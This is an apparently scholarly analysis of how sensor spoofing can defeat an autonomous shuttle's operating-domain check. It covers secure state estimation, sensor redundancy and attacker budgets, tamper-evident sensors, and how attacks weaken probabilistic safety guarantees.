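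The experiment by Khan and colleagues provides little evidence for their conclusion about fusion. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The software reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene. But the detector was PointPillars, which they list elsewhere in the paper as a lidar-only method. Such a detector would report a pedestrian from a realistic cluster of points whatever the camera recorded.

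*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which sensor fusion prevented a collision. A car with automatic emergency braking drove at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who stepped out from behind parked vehicles while an attacker jammed the car's radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian too late and hit them, but with a camera added, it stopped safely. Jamming is easier for fusion to handle than spoofing, however, because a missing radar reading doesn't contradict the camera, whereas a false one may.

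### Vehicles without separate stages

Zhang et al. and Xu et al. both exclude end-to-end driving, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. Xu et al. said such systems were mostly academic and not ready for commercial use, but carmakers now sell driver-assistance systems built largely this way. An end-to-end network may have no separate tracker or predictor to filter out errors, though it may have learned to do something similar. The graph would need a new set of nodes to represent such a network.

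In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested small robot cars with very little filtering. On each car, a neural network used images from one camera, without sensor fusion, to choose a point to steer towards. When the researchers projected false lane lines onto the track, the steering deviated strongly while processing time and frame rate stayed normal. A monitor that checked only whether the computer was running properly would have missed the attack. The result is only weak evidence about road vehicles, because the cars moved at 1 to 2 m/s and road vehicles use larger networks trained on far more data.

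### Evidence from outside research

These reviews collect research papers, so they can't show how often anyone maliciously attacks the sensors of road vehicles in service. Khan and colleagues mention 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the American regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total doesn't separate attacks from ordinary errors. The San Francisco protesters deliberately interfered with driverless taxis in service, but they used real traffic cones rather than false readings.

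GNSS interference is much better documented than attacks on car sensors, partly because ships and airliners broadcast their positions and most cars do not. If a lidar attack hid a pedestrian, the crash could look like an ordinary detection failure unless the operator had kept the raw data and knew what to look for. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

A lidar attack needs equipment aimed at a particular car, whereas false satellite signals can affect every receiver in a wide area. For a road vehicle, a false position is probably the most likely of these false readings.

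### A domain check with less filtering

The architecture in Zhang and colleagues' review consists of perception, positioning, prediction, planning and control. It has no separate check on the operating domain, so we can only infer how such a check would respond to an attack.

Suppose the shuttle is 12 km along its road, past the 10 km limit of its domain but still on its map, when its satellite position suddenly jumps back to 8 km. Its positioning software rejects the reading as an outlier and uses lidar to keep the shuttle in its lane. But if the domain check takes its position directly from the satellite receiver, it returns "inside". The filtering protects the steering but not the check, so the shuttle drives normally outside its domain and shows no steering fault that might have warned someone.

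The geofences on older DJI drones are the closest real example. Besides the forced landings, Xu and colleagues describe attacks that use false positions to make DJI drones enter no-fly zones. It is a false acceptance when a drone enters a no-fly zone because it appears to be elsewhere. This supports the inference for a simple check on one sensor, but not for a road vehicle whose check uses several sensors.

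Engineers could filter the check's readings over time. In simulations by Shimizu and colleagues, the emergency braking system confirmed an object only after detecting it in at least M of N successive sensing periods. Under radar jamming, requiring two detections in two periods led to fewer crashes than requiring nine in twelve, but the car sometimes braked too early. At ten periods a second, nine detections take almost a second, and a car at 25 km/h travels about 6 m in that time.

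In a domain check, such a filter makes it harder for an attacker to cause a false exit but easier to hide a real one. If a single "outside" reading triggers the fallback, an attacker can cause a false exit with one brief success. But to keep the shuttle running outside its domain for a minute, at ten readings a second, the attacker must falsify all 600 readings. If each attempt to falsify a reading independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole attack would work about once in 400 tries. If the check instead waits for nine "outside" readings out of twelve, brief false exits become much harder to cause, but the occasional true reading no longer stops the shuttle. Filtering over time makes little difference against a spoofer who has fully taken over a satellite receiver, because that spoofer controls almost every reading.

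Comparing different sensors can help against both errors. The simplest way is to give the domain check the same fused position that the steering uses, which would expose the 4 km jump. But if a gradual takeover shifts the fused position, the vehicle leaves its approved road while the check, using the same false estimate, still returns "inside".

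## How many sensors can lie before the check fails

Comparing sensors works only while enough of them are intact, meaning not falsified. How many are enough depends on the attacker budget k, the largest number of sensors an analysis assumes an adversary can falsify at once. Control theorists have an exact answer for a simplified model of a vehicle. Their field, *secure state estimation*, studies how to work out a system's true state when some readings are false.

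### Observability

In the simplified model, the state follows a linear rule and the sensors have no noise:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ + aₜ

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The vector aₜ is what the attacker adds to the readings. Its entries are zero for intact sensors and can take any value for falsified ones. Known steering and braking commands would add a term that a computer can subtract.

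A system is *observable* if, without an attack, two different states never produce the same sequence of readings. Suppose the shuttle moves at a constant speed, and its state is its distance along the road and that speed. A position sensor makes this state observable, because readings of 8,000 m and 8,011 m one second apart determine both the position and the speed, 11 m/s. A wheel sensor that measures only speed does not make it observable, because a speed of 11 m/s is compatible with any position.

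For a state of n numbers, engineers can test observability by stacking the matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ and checking that the result has rank n. With one-second steps, the position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. The wheel sensor gives (0, 1) twice, so its readings never depend on the position.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *k-sparse observable* if it stays observable after any k sensors are removed. They prove that the readings determine the true state despite up to k falsified sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. In their model, the attacker can give the falsified sensors any values but cannot change which sensors it falsifies. The designer knows k but not which sensors are falsified.

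### Why the number doubles

The proof depends on finding two states that can produce the same readings. Suppose that removing a certain set of 2k sensors leaves the system unobservable. Then there are two different states, x and x′, such that each remaining sensor gives the same readings in both. If we divide the removed sensors into two groups of k, the attacker can produce one set of readings in two ways.

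| What really happened | Group 1 | Group 2 | Remaining sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State is x, attacker falsifies group 1 | as in x′ | as in x | same in both states |
| State is x′, attacker falsifies group 2 | as in x′ | as in x | same in both states |

The rows are identical, so no algorithm can determine the true state from the readings, however much computing power it has.

For the other direction, suppose that two states, x and x′, both explain the readings, each with at most k falsified sensors. Then at most 2k sensors are falsified under at least one of the explanations. The rest are intact under both, so their readings must be the same in x and x′. If the system is still observable from those sensors, x and x′ are the same state.

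Therefore, no method can always recover the state if an attacker controls half the sensors or more, because removing 2k of them would leave none. If every sensor measures the unknown quantity directly, 2k + 1 sensors are enough. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) points this out for a state that is a single number. For example, three position sensors can cope with one that gives false readings, and five can cope with two.

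An extra sensor may not increase the number of false sensors a check can tolerate if it measures a different quantity. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives an abstract example with five sensors, up to two of which may be false, where one sensor gives the same reading in both of the states being compared. A shuttle with four position sensors and a wheel-speed sensor is one such case. If two position sensors read 8 km and two read 12 km, the wheel-speed sensor can't show which pair is right, so the shuttle can tolerate only one false sensor.

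Real vehicles turn and brake, which makes their motion nonlinear. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2015) proves the same 2k condition for nonlinear systems and applies its method to a four-rotor drone. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar doubling when the attacker can also alter some of the commands that reach the motors or brakes.

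### Detecting an attack without locating it

Detecting an attack on k sensors takes only k-sparse observability, while recovering the state takes 2k-sparse observability. An attack stays hidden only if a single state x′ fits all the readings, true and false. The intact sensors' readings also fit the true state x. If the system is observable from any p − k of its p sensors, x′ must therefore equal x, and the attacker has changed nothing.

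Mishra and colleagues compare this with error-correcting codes. If someone sends a message three times, the recipient can correct one altered copy by majority vote. If two copies may be altered, the recipient can still notice that something is wrong, but can't trust the majority. Three position sensors have the same limits.

If the shuttle has only two sensors, and one reads 8 km and the other 12 km, the domain check can detect that at least one reading is false but not whether the shuttle has passed the 10 km limit. It still has to return an answer. If it returns "outside" whenever it detects an attack, one false sensor is enough to stop the shuttle.

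### Three position sensors

Give the shuttle three position sensors, each accurate to within 0.1 km when intact, and suppose that the other conditions of its domain hold. The sensors read 9.5, 9.5 and 12 km. There are two obvious explanations:

- The shuttle is at 9.5 km, inside its domain, and an attacker has falsified the third sensor.
- The shuttle is at 12 km, outside its domain, and an attacker has falsified the first two.

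The readings are the same under both explanations, so a check can rule out the second if it assumes at most one false sensor, but not if it allows for two.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, studied what a controller can do when several states remain possible. Their controller finds every *plausible* state, meaning one that agrees with at least p − k of the p sensors, and chooses an action that is safe for all of them. If the system is k-sparse observable, the number of plausible states is finite. If not, some attacks make it infinite.

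The same idea gives a rule for a domain check. The version here, with its proof, is a derivation for the shuttle and not a result from their paper. Write y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the three readings, and let

P = { s : |yᵢ − s| ≤ 0.1 km for at least 3 − k of the sensors }

The check returns "inside" only if P contains at least one position and every position in P is inside the domain. The first condition matters when P is empty. If k = 1, for example, readings of 2, 5 and 9 km leave no plausible position, so more than one sensor must be wrong. Without the first condition, the check would still return "inside" because P contains no position outside the domain.

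For readings of 9.5, 9.5 and 12 km, the answer depends on the budget.

| Budget | Plausible positions | Answer | If the truth is 9.5 km | If the truth is 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 9.4–9.6 km | inside | correct | false acceptance |
| k = 2 | 9.4–9.6 km and 11.9–12.1 km | outside | false rejection | correct |

The rule never makes a false acceptance while the attacker stays within the budget of k false sensors. Let s be the true position. At least 3 − k sensors are intact, and each reads within 0.1 km of s, so s belongs to P. If the check returns "inside", every position in P is inside the domain, including s.

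The false acceptance in the table is consistent with this proof, because it involved two false sensors and the check allowed for only one. The proof holds for any number of sensors and any shape of domain, and it doesn't require observability. A vehicle with too few sensors would still be protected from false acceptance, but so many positions might be plausible that the check would seldom let it run.

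### The cost of a larger budget

Setting k = 2 lets an attacker who controls one sensor stop the shuttle at any time, because any position that agrees with a single sensor then counts as plausible. If the attacker makes that sensor read 12 km, the shuttle will stop, even if it is at 5 km and the other two sensors are right.

With k = 1, the same attacker can't cause a false exit at 5 km. A false position would have to agree with a second sensor, and every position that agrees with an intact sensor is within 0.2 km of the true position. The attacker could cause a false exit only between 9.8 and 10 km, where ordinary errors could also cause one.

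No cleverer rule avoids this trade-off. Start with three readings of 5 km and change them to 12 km one at a time:

(5, 5, 5) → (12, 5, 5) → (12, 12, 5) → (12, 12, 12)

Any useful check accepts the first set and rejects the last, so its answer must change somewhere in between. Suppose it accepts (12, 5, 5) and rejects (12, 12, 5). An attacker with two sensors can then produce (12, 5, 5) when the shuttle is really at 12 km, causing a false acceptance, or (12, 12, 5) when it is really at 5 km, causing a false exit. If the check also rejects (12, 5, 5), a false acceptance takes three sensors but a false exit takes only one. Accepting both sets does the reverse.

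In general, let m be the smallest number of falsified sensors that can cause a false acceptance, and m′ the smallest number that can cause a false exit. By the same argument, for p sensors,

m + m′ ≤ p + 1

The plausible-position rule reaches this limit when the shuttle is well away from its boundary.

| Position sensors | Budget k in the rule | Sensors needed for a false acceptance | Sensors needed for a false exit |
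|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring one more false reading to cause either error therefore takes two more sensors. If the budget covers only three, the designer has to decide which error is worse. The answer isn't obvious for a shuttle with a level crossing on its route, because a false exit could leave it on the tracks.

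*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a more general result for *runtime assurance*, a design in which a monitor hands control from an unverified program to a verified fallback. With too little redundancy, an attacker can make a safe course of events and an unsafe one look identical, so every monitor must either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger. Al-Eryani finds that the best monitor considers all plausible states, as the shuttle's rule does.

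A fallback also has to be safe for every plausible state, and sometimes no such action exists. For example, if a vehicle could be either at a level crossing at 9.5 km, where stopping is dangerous, or at roadworks at 12 km, where driving on is dangerous, neither action is safe for both positions. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a filter that corrects unsafe commands. The filter keeps the system safe with 2k-sparse observability, but with only k-sparse observability it does so only if it can always find a suitable command, which is generally difficult to verify in advance.

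### Asking an easier question

A domain check only has to determine whether the shuttle is before or after the 10 km mark, not its full state. A camera that recognises a bridge at that point can help, even though it can't distinguish 3 km from 7 km.

Al-Eryani shows that a monitor needs redundancy only for the quantity that decides safety. In the mobile phone network studied, this doubled or tripled the number of false measurements the monitor could tolerate for some safety conditions, but brought no gain for others.

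Knowing which sensors an attacker can't reach helps even more. If one position sensor is certain to be intact, the check can use it alone, however many of the others are false. In Al-Eryani's network, three trusted measurements raised the number of false ones it could tolerate from two to six. For the shuttle, protecting one good sensor could help more than adding several exposed ones, provided the protection holds.

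### What noise changes

Without noise, intact position sensors agree exactly, so any disagreement reveals an attack. Noise makes small differences normal, so the shuttle needs a tolerance, such as the 0.1 km in the rule. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) treats a sensor as attack-free if its reading differs from the expected one by no more than a known noise limit. The method can then recover the state only to within a certain error.

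If at most one of the shuttle's three sensors is false, any position that agrees with two of them agrees with at least one intact sensor. That sensor's reading is within 0.1 km of the shuttle's true position, so the error in the agreed position is at most 0.2 km.

But many kinds of noise have no firm limit. If an intact sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 33 m, about one reading in 370 is off by more than 0.1 km. Such a reading counts toward the k false readings the proof allows, just as a forged one does. If an attacker has already falsified one sensor, an error this large in a second makes two, and the proof for k = 1 no longer covers that moment. A wider tolerance would make this rarer but also force the shuttle to stop farther from its boundary.

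Mishra and colleagues handle noise that has no upper limit by averaging over time. For three sensors with one false, their method estimates the state from each pair alone and checks how well the estimate predicts that pair's own readings. If the average squared difference is close to what noise alone would cause, the method accepts the pair. Averaging makes the test more precise because, over 100 readings with independent errors, a typical error of 33 m shrinks to 3.3 m.

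An accepted pair may still include the false sensor, but to pass the test, an attacker must keep the false readings so close to the true ones that they do little harm. Mishra and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period and with high probability, the average squared error is hardly larger than with the worst set of p − k intact sensors. No method can guarantee better, because the attacker could make k sensors useless, for example by setting them to zero.

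In a simulation with five sensors, two of them attacked, only the attack-free set passed out of the ten possible sets of three. The attack signal was random, so this result is little evidence of how the check would handle a skilled attacker, a case that only the proof covers. The shuttle has only three pairs to test, but searching through sets becomes slow for large systems. With 15 sensors, five of them attacked, there are 3,003 sets to consider, although a smarter search found the right one about ten times faster.

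Noise also blurs the distinction between observable and unobservable. Perfect sensors could tell the approved road from the service road beside it, but coarse network positions can't do so reliably. Al-Eryani found that an error of a fraction of a per cent in the model of the system could change the calculated attacker budget threefold. The exact test checks only whether two states differ, not by how much, so a published budget should come with the smallest difference it relies on.

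### Slow drift

An attacker can exploit the tolerance by shifting a reading slowly. Suppose one of the three position sensors drifts by 1 m every second, as in the earlier example, and an intact sensor has no error. Some position is consistent with both readings until the gap between them reaches 200 m, which takes three minutes and 20 seconds. A detector that only checks whether the two readings are consistent raises no alarm before then.

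The plausible-position rule doesn't depend on that alarm. With k = 1, the true position stays in P however slowly the false sensor drifts, because the two intact sensors still support it. The rule fails if the drift spreads to a second sensor. This could happen if the vehicle uses satellite positions to correct its inertial estimate and then counts the two as separate sensors, or if a fusion filter like Apollo's gives the check one combined position. The check should therefore compare the sensors' readings before the software combines them.

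The proofs for averaging over time assume that the attacker keeps to the same sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, defends this assumption because taking over a sensor usually takes a while and an attacker who has one is likely to keep it. That is reasonable for a hacked device but less convincing for a roadside laser, which an attacker might move from one lidar to another within the test period. Each sensor would then give false readings for only part of the time, but fewer than p − k might be intact throughout. The plausible-position rule avoids this problem by using readings from only one moment.

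### One attack, several sensors

All these results are stated in numbers of sensors, but an attacker may be able to falsify several sensors at once. For example, the shuttle's first two position sensors could be satellite receivers and the third a lidar that matches its surroundings to a map. If the shuttle is at 12 km, one transmitter sending a false satellite signal could make both receivers read 9.5 km while the lidar still reads 12 km. These are the readings from the earlier example, and the check with k = 1 accepts them.

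Majority voting is harmful when two of three sensors share a weakness, because their false readings can outvote the correct one. Shared weaknesses also matter for random faults. If each of three independent sensors is false 1% of the time, at least two are false at once about 0.03% of the time. If two of them always fail together, this rises to 1%, more than 30 times as often.

Counting groups of sensors can repair the rule, where each group contains all the sensors that one attack could falsify. If an attacker can control k groups, a position is plausible when it agrees with every sensor outside some k groups. The proof of soundness still holds, because the true position agrees with every sensor outside the groups under attack. The example has two groups, the satellite receivers and the lidar. With k = 1, both 9.5 and 12 km are plausible, so the check returns "outside". However, a false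 lidar reading could now stop the shuttle too. Avoiding that would require a third group, such as position from the mobile phone network.

The number of sensors on a drone depends on whether identical units are counted separately. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) tested a drone with 11 sensors of five types: three gyroscopes, three accelerometers, three magnetometers, one GPS receiver and one barometer. They count an attack on a type as an attack on every unit of it, which is sensible because sound that disturbs one gyroscope will probably disturb an identical one beside it. Even five may overstate the number of independent sensors. In an experiment they cite, sound and magnetic signals together falsified gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer readings and defeated sensor fusion.

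Deciding which sensors belong in the same group is difficult. A camera and a lidar work on different principles, but one real object on the road can mislead both. Two positioning methods may use the same stored map, or one may use the other's result as its starting point. Engineers therefore have to judge how many independent groups there are, rather than count the sensors on a parts list.

### Recovering from an attack

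If the vehicle can work out which sensor is false, it can ignore that one and continue with the rest instead of stopping. Dash and colleagues built a system called DeLorean that does this for drones and small ground vehicles. They point out that an attacker might capture a drone that lands as soon as it detects an attack.

DeLorean runs after a separate attack detector raises an alarm. It checks each part of the vehicle's estimated state, such as its position, speed or heading, for sudden changes over four consecutive time steps. If a change is much larger than in normal operation, DeLorean treats readings from the sensor type behind it as false. It replaces that sensor's contribution with a prediction based on the last trusted state and a model of how the vehicle moves, and continues to use the intact sensors.

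The researchers compared this with an earlier recovery method that ignores every sensor once an alarm sounds. A simulated mission counted as a success if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Sensor types attacked, out of five | DeLorean: success | DeLorean: crashes | Ignoring all sensors: success | Ignoring all sensors: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
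| 2 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 4% | 82% | 4% |
| 5 | 82% | 4% | 82% | 4% |

Vehicles using two other methods, which rely on a predictive model of the vehicle, crashed in every mission with three or more sensor types under attack. On four real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in every mission with up to three types attacked and in 80% of those with all five attacked, without a crash. In simulation, it correctly identified the attacked sensors 95% of the time. It also wrongly flagged a sensor as attacked in one of 20 missions without an attack.

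These results are compatible with the theorem, which rules out recovery once half the sensors are false. The theorem assumes that the sensors are the vehicle's only source of information about its state, and it requires recovery to succeed against every possible attack. DeLorean starts from a trusted past state, and the experiments tested it against particular attacks of limited duration. A prediction from the last trusted state can be accurate enough over half a minute to bring the vehicle within 10 m of its target, but its errors would accumulate over a long journey.

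The trusted past state is also the weak point, because Dash and colleagues assume that the vehicle starts in a place free of attack, where it can record true readings. If someone begins spoofing a shuttle's satellite position in the depot overnight, the stored history is false from the start of the drive.

Slow attacks can later corrupt the stored history. False GPS positions that changed gradually went unnoticed for about 15 to 18 seconds, so the researchers made DeLorean's recording window at least that long. In one simulated test, a growing error on all sensors still escaped detection in the first window and entered the history. The drone had strayed 3.28 m by then, but it recovered. The researchers carried out all the attacks by changing sensor readings in software, not by sending real radio or sound signals, and the routes had no obstacles.

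A trusted start would help the shuttle even without a full recovery system. Staff could check a fixed marker each morning to confirm that the shuttle is at 0 km. A wheel sensor could then measure the distance travelled from there, and a 1% error would be only 0.1 km by the end of the route. The wheel sensor, which couldn't break a tie before, would now count as another position sensor. It would still need protection, because researchers have spoofed the wheel-speed sensors of anti-lock brakes without opening them.

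## What a guarantee can promise when its domain check can be falsified

Counting sensors shows how many false readings a domain check can tolerate. To see what this means for a passenger, we can write out the argument that the shuttle is safe and find the step that fails when a reading is false.

### The argument in three premises

1. Whenever the shuttle is inside its domain, it is safe.
2. The shuttle operates only while its check returns "inside".
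3. The check returns "inside" only when the shuttle is inside its domain.

It follows that the shuttle is safe whenever it operates. While it operates, the check returns "inside" (premise 2), so the shuttle is inside its domain (premise 3) and therefore safe (premise 1). "Operating" here excludes the fallback, which needs its own guarantee.

The verifier proves premise 1 from the world model. Ordinary software verification and testing can support premise 2, which concerns the shuttle's program and brakes. Spoofing attacks premise 3, which links the readings to the world. If a false signal makes the sensor read 8 km when the shuttle is at 12 km, premises 1 and 2 are still true but premise 3 is false, so the conclusion no longer follows.

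A proof that the shuttle brakes for pedestrians also assumes that the sensor readings are accurate, so from here on, accurate readings count as one of the domain's conditions. Under this definition, hiding a pedestrian from the lidar violates premise 3 too.

The same argument works with probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that the shuttle causes harm inside its domain during a trip, and p₃ the chance of a false acceptance during that trip. If premise 2 holds, then

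P(harm while operating) ≤ p₁ + p₃

If p₁ is one in a billion and p₃ is one in a thousand, the bound is about one in a thousand. Making the proof of premise 1 a thousand times stronger would barely change it. To lower the bound, the shuttle's makers have to strengthen premise 3 or replace it with something that doesn't depend on readings.

### Putting the attacker into the world model

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has a place for an attacker, because its world model produces observations as well as states. They suggest modelling people by *nondeterminism*: the model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every one of them. A modeller could treat an attacker in the same way. Let Y_A(x) be the set of readings that the shuttle could receive in state x, including all those an attacker could cause. The verifier then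 has to prove that

h(y) = "outside" for every x ∉ D and every y ∈ Y_A(x)

This turns premise 3 into a theorem about the model, and the proof doesn't need to know how often anyone attacks.

It is hard to decide how large Y_A(x), the set of readings the attacker can produce at x, should be. If the attacker can produce any reading anywhere, the only check that never wrongly returns "inside" is one that always returns "outside". A useful attacker model therefore has to rule out some attacks, and the guarantee holds only while real attackers can't carry them out.

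Such limits can go out of date quickly. The number of false points that attackers could place in a lidar's point cloud grew about thirtyfold between 2020 and 2023. A proof from 2020 that allowed for ten times the known number would have been obsolete by 2023, even if it contained no mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that one system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the social world. Engineers can model an antenna precisely, but the signals it receives depend partly on what a spoofer decides to transmit.

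If the world model is a trained neural network, its accuracy on ordinary trips can be misleading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey such models in *Towards Safe World Models* and conclude that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. A learned model condenses past observations into an internal state, which may be good enough for its task and still omit something needed to choose a safe action. For instance, a model trained on ordinary trips might predict the shuttle's next satellite position reading very well without representing where the signal came from, because in training it always came from satellites. Adding simulated attacks to the training data would help only against attacks similar to the simulated ones.

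### Stating the guarantee for a fixed attacker budget

An attacker budget is one way to limit Y_A(x). If the shuttle has three independent groups of position sensors, its makers could promise that premise 3 holds for position as long as no more than one group gives false readings. The sensor-counting result supports this promise if the engineers have grouped the sensors correctly and intact sensors stay within their stated error.

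The guarantee applies only if the attacker stays within the budget of one false group. The shuttle can't check this condition, because two false groups that agree can outvote the true one. Investigators might be able to check whether it was met after a crash, if the operator has kept the raw data.

The same problem affects calculations based on redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. They suggest that this could apply to object detection with different sensors. For n = 1,000, the limit is one joint failure in a million uses. But suppose an attacker defeats both sensors in one use out of every 10,000. The chance of a joint failure is then about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the calculated figure. Tests with random faults could confirm independence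 and still miss this, because an attacker looks for a weakness that the sensors share.

A budget also counts false sensors without measuring how hard each one is to falsify. Falsifying one may require an elaborate roadside laser system or just a projector after dark. The guarantee would be more informative if it specified the attacks it covers, such as one false satellite signal or one roadside laser, but not both at once.

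### Enforcing the domain physically

A physical barrier can replace premise 3 for some attributes. Suppose the shuttle has no battery for driving and draws its power from an overhead wire, like a trolleybus. The wire ends at 9.9 km, and the brakes engage automatically when the power fails. From 40 km/h, braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle stops about 15 m past the end of the wire, so no false reading can make it drive to 12 km. Without the automatic brakes, a shuttle slowed only by rolling resistance, at 0.1 m/s², could coast for about 600 m on a flat road.

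A speed limiter works in the same way only if it doesn't rely on a sensor. An electronic limiter that reads a wheel-speed sensor is really another check. A motor geared so that it can't drive the shuttle faster than 40 km/h needs no reading, but the shuttle could still go faster downhill. If it starts a descent at speed v₀ and drops by a height H, conservation of energy gives

v² ≤ v₀² + 2gH

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Starting at 40 km/h, a drop of 10 m allows at most 64 km/h. The bound holds whatever the sensors report, but it depends on knowing the height of the hill.

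A time limit can also bound the shuttle's position. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shuttle that starts at 0 km and can't exceed 40 km/h can't pass the 10 km mark within 15 minutes. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough for this, because an error of one second adds at most about 11 m of travel, but the clock must not take its time from satellites. But if stops reduce the average speed to 25 km/h, the 15 minutes run out after 6.25 km, and staff would have to confirm the shuttle's position before extending its permission to drive.

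All these limits assume that the wire, gears and clock are intact, and they cover only part of the domain. A fence can keep a vehicle on a test track and pedestrians off it, but it can't keep out rain. The makers can't build a wall across a public road at 10 km, because other traffic has to pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues list geofencing among the partial successes that may be feasible even if their more ambitious proposals fail. A software geofence is a domain check on position, so a proof that its code is correct does not protect it from a false position reading. A physical wire too short to reach the boundary would keep the system inside even if the reading were false.

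### Tamper-evident sensors

Another repair is to make the sensors more trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by two of their co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for *provably compliant systems*. These systems are built on simple devices, including sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. The devices also follow a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering.

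One such protection is *zeroization*, in which hardware erases its secret cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it. In the shuttle, each sensor could sign its readings with a secret key, and the check would accept only readings with a valid signature. If somebody opened a sensor, it would erase its key and could no longer sign its readings, so the check would treat them as missing.

A valid signature proves that a particular sensor produced the reading, but not that the sensor was measuring an ordinary scene. An authenticated camera can record an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and an authenticated satellite signal can reach a receiver through a relay. The table applies this distinction to attacks from earlier sections. The last column is inferred from how the protection works, because the researchers did not test authenticated sensors.

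| Attack | Where the false information enters | Would tamper evidence reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| False positions sent to the autopilot as GPS data | between sensor and computer | yes, because they have no valid signature |
| Tape over a lens | outer surface of the sensor | only if the protection covers that surface |
| Radio interference with a lidar's circuits | inside the sensor | only if the protection covers such interference |
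| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | light reaching the sensor | no, unless the lidar can recognise its own pulses |
| Relayed satellite signals | before the antenna | no |
| Projected pedestrian | the scene itself | no |

Tamper evidence also creates a way to cause a false exit. Anyone who can reach a sensor can damage it until it erases its key, and the shuttle then loses that sensor's readings. Tamper evidence can still be very useful in combination with a budget. A sealed wheel sensor that measures distance from a known start relies on the shuttle's own wheels, so its reading would be hard to falsify with a distant transmitter.

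### Adding attacks to the probability bound

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ applies when a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, the probability of safety is at least 0.990. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take almost 17 minutes, roughly one run along the shuttle's route.

Now suppose that attackers target one trip in 20 and that 90% of attacks cause a false acceptance. The guarantee promises nothing on those trips, which are 4.5% of the total. If ordinary errors are as rare as before on the others, the bound for a randomly chosen trip is

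(1 − 0.05 × 0.9) × (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.955 × 0.990 ≈ 0.945

Both attack figures are invented, but they show how little a better model of ordinary errors can help. The next table keeps the 90% success rate and varies the other numbers.

| Trips attacked | Bound with ε = 10⁻⁶ | Bound with ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.990 | 0.99999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| all | 0.099 | 0.100 |

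Including attacks in ε may not give a valid bound, because the formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*, and an attacker can violate that condition. Suppose an attacker strikes every trip exactly once, at a random step. Considered alone, each of the 10,000 steps has a one in 10,000 chance of being attacked. Setting ε to that value gives a bound of about 0.37, although every trip is attacked. The formula fails because the longer a trip goes without an attack, the more likely one becomes at the next step, and an attack is certain at the last step if none has happened before it.

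Long attacks distort the result in the other direction. If 4.5% of trips are under successful attack from start to finish, the average error rate per step is 0.045, and the formula gives practically zero even though 95.5% of trips are unaffected. The formula therefore needs a separate term for attacks, counted per trip.

### Why past driving can't fix the attack rate

An operator might estimate the attack rate from its records. If 3,000 trips pass without an attack, the rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, assuming that the operator would have noticed every attack and that future trips will resemble past ones.

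Successful spoofing makes the first assumption doubtful. If a false signal takes the shuttle past its limit and nothing goes wrong, the log records an ordinary trip that ended inside the domain, so the shuttle's records undercount the attacks that defeated its domain check.

The rate can also change suddenly, because it depends on people's aims. Regular spoofing on the India–Pakistan border began around the end of May 2024, and no one could have predicted it from the previous month's flight records. The cone protests in San Francisco were a response to a planned expansion of driverless taxis. A new tool or a published method could also cause a sudden increase in spoofing. So could the guarantee itself, if a city removes the safety drivers because of it and the vehicles become a more attractive target.

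The 90% success rate depends on the attacker's preparation as well as on the vehicle. FusionRipper worked better with settings tuned to each recording, and an attacker who can practise on the same model of car can raise the rate before the first real attempt.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that empirical evaluations are likely to be inadequate in adversarial settings, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The same reasoning applies to an ε estimated from past driving. Publishing the 0.990 as a bound for trips without an attack beyond the stated budget, and describing the attack risk separately, would be more honest than combining them in one number that rests on a guess.

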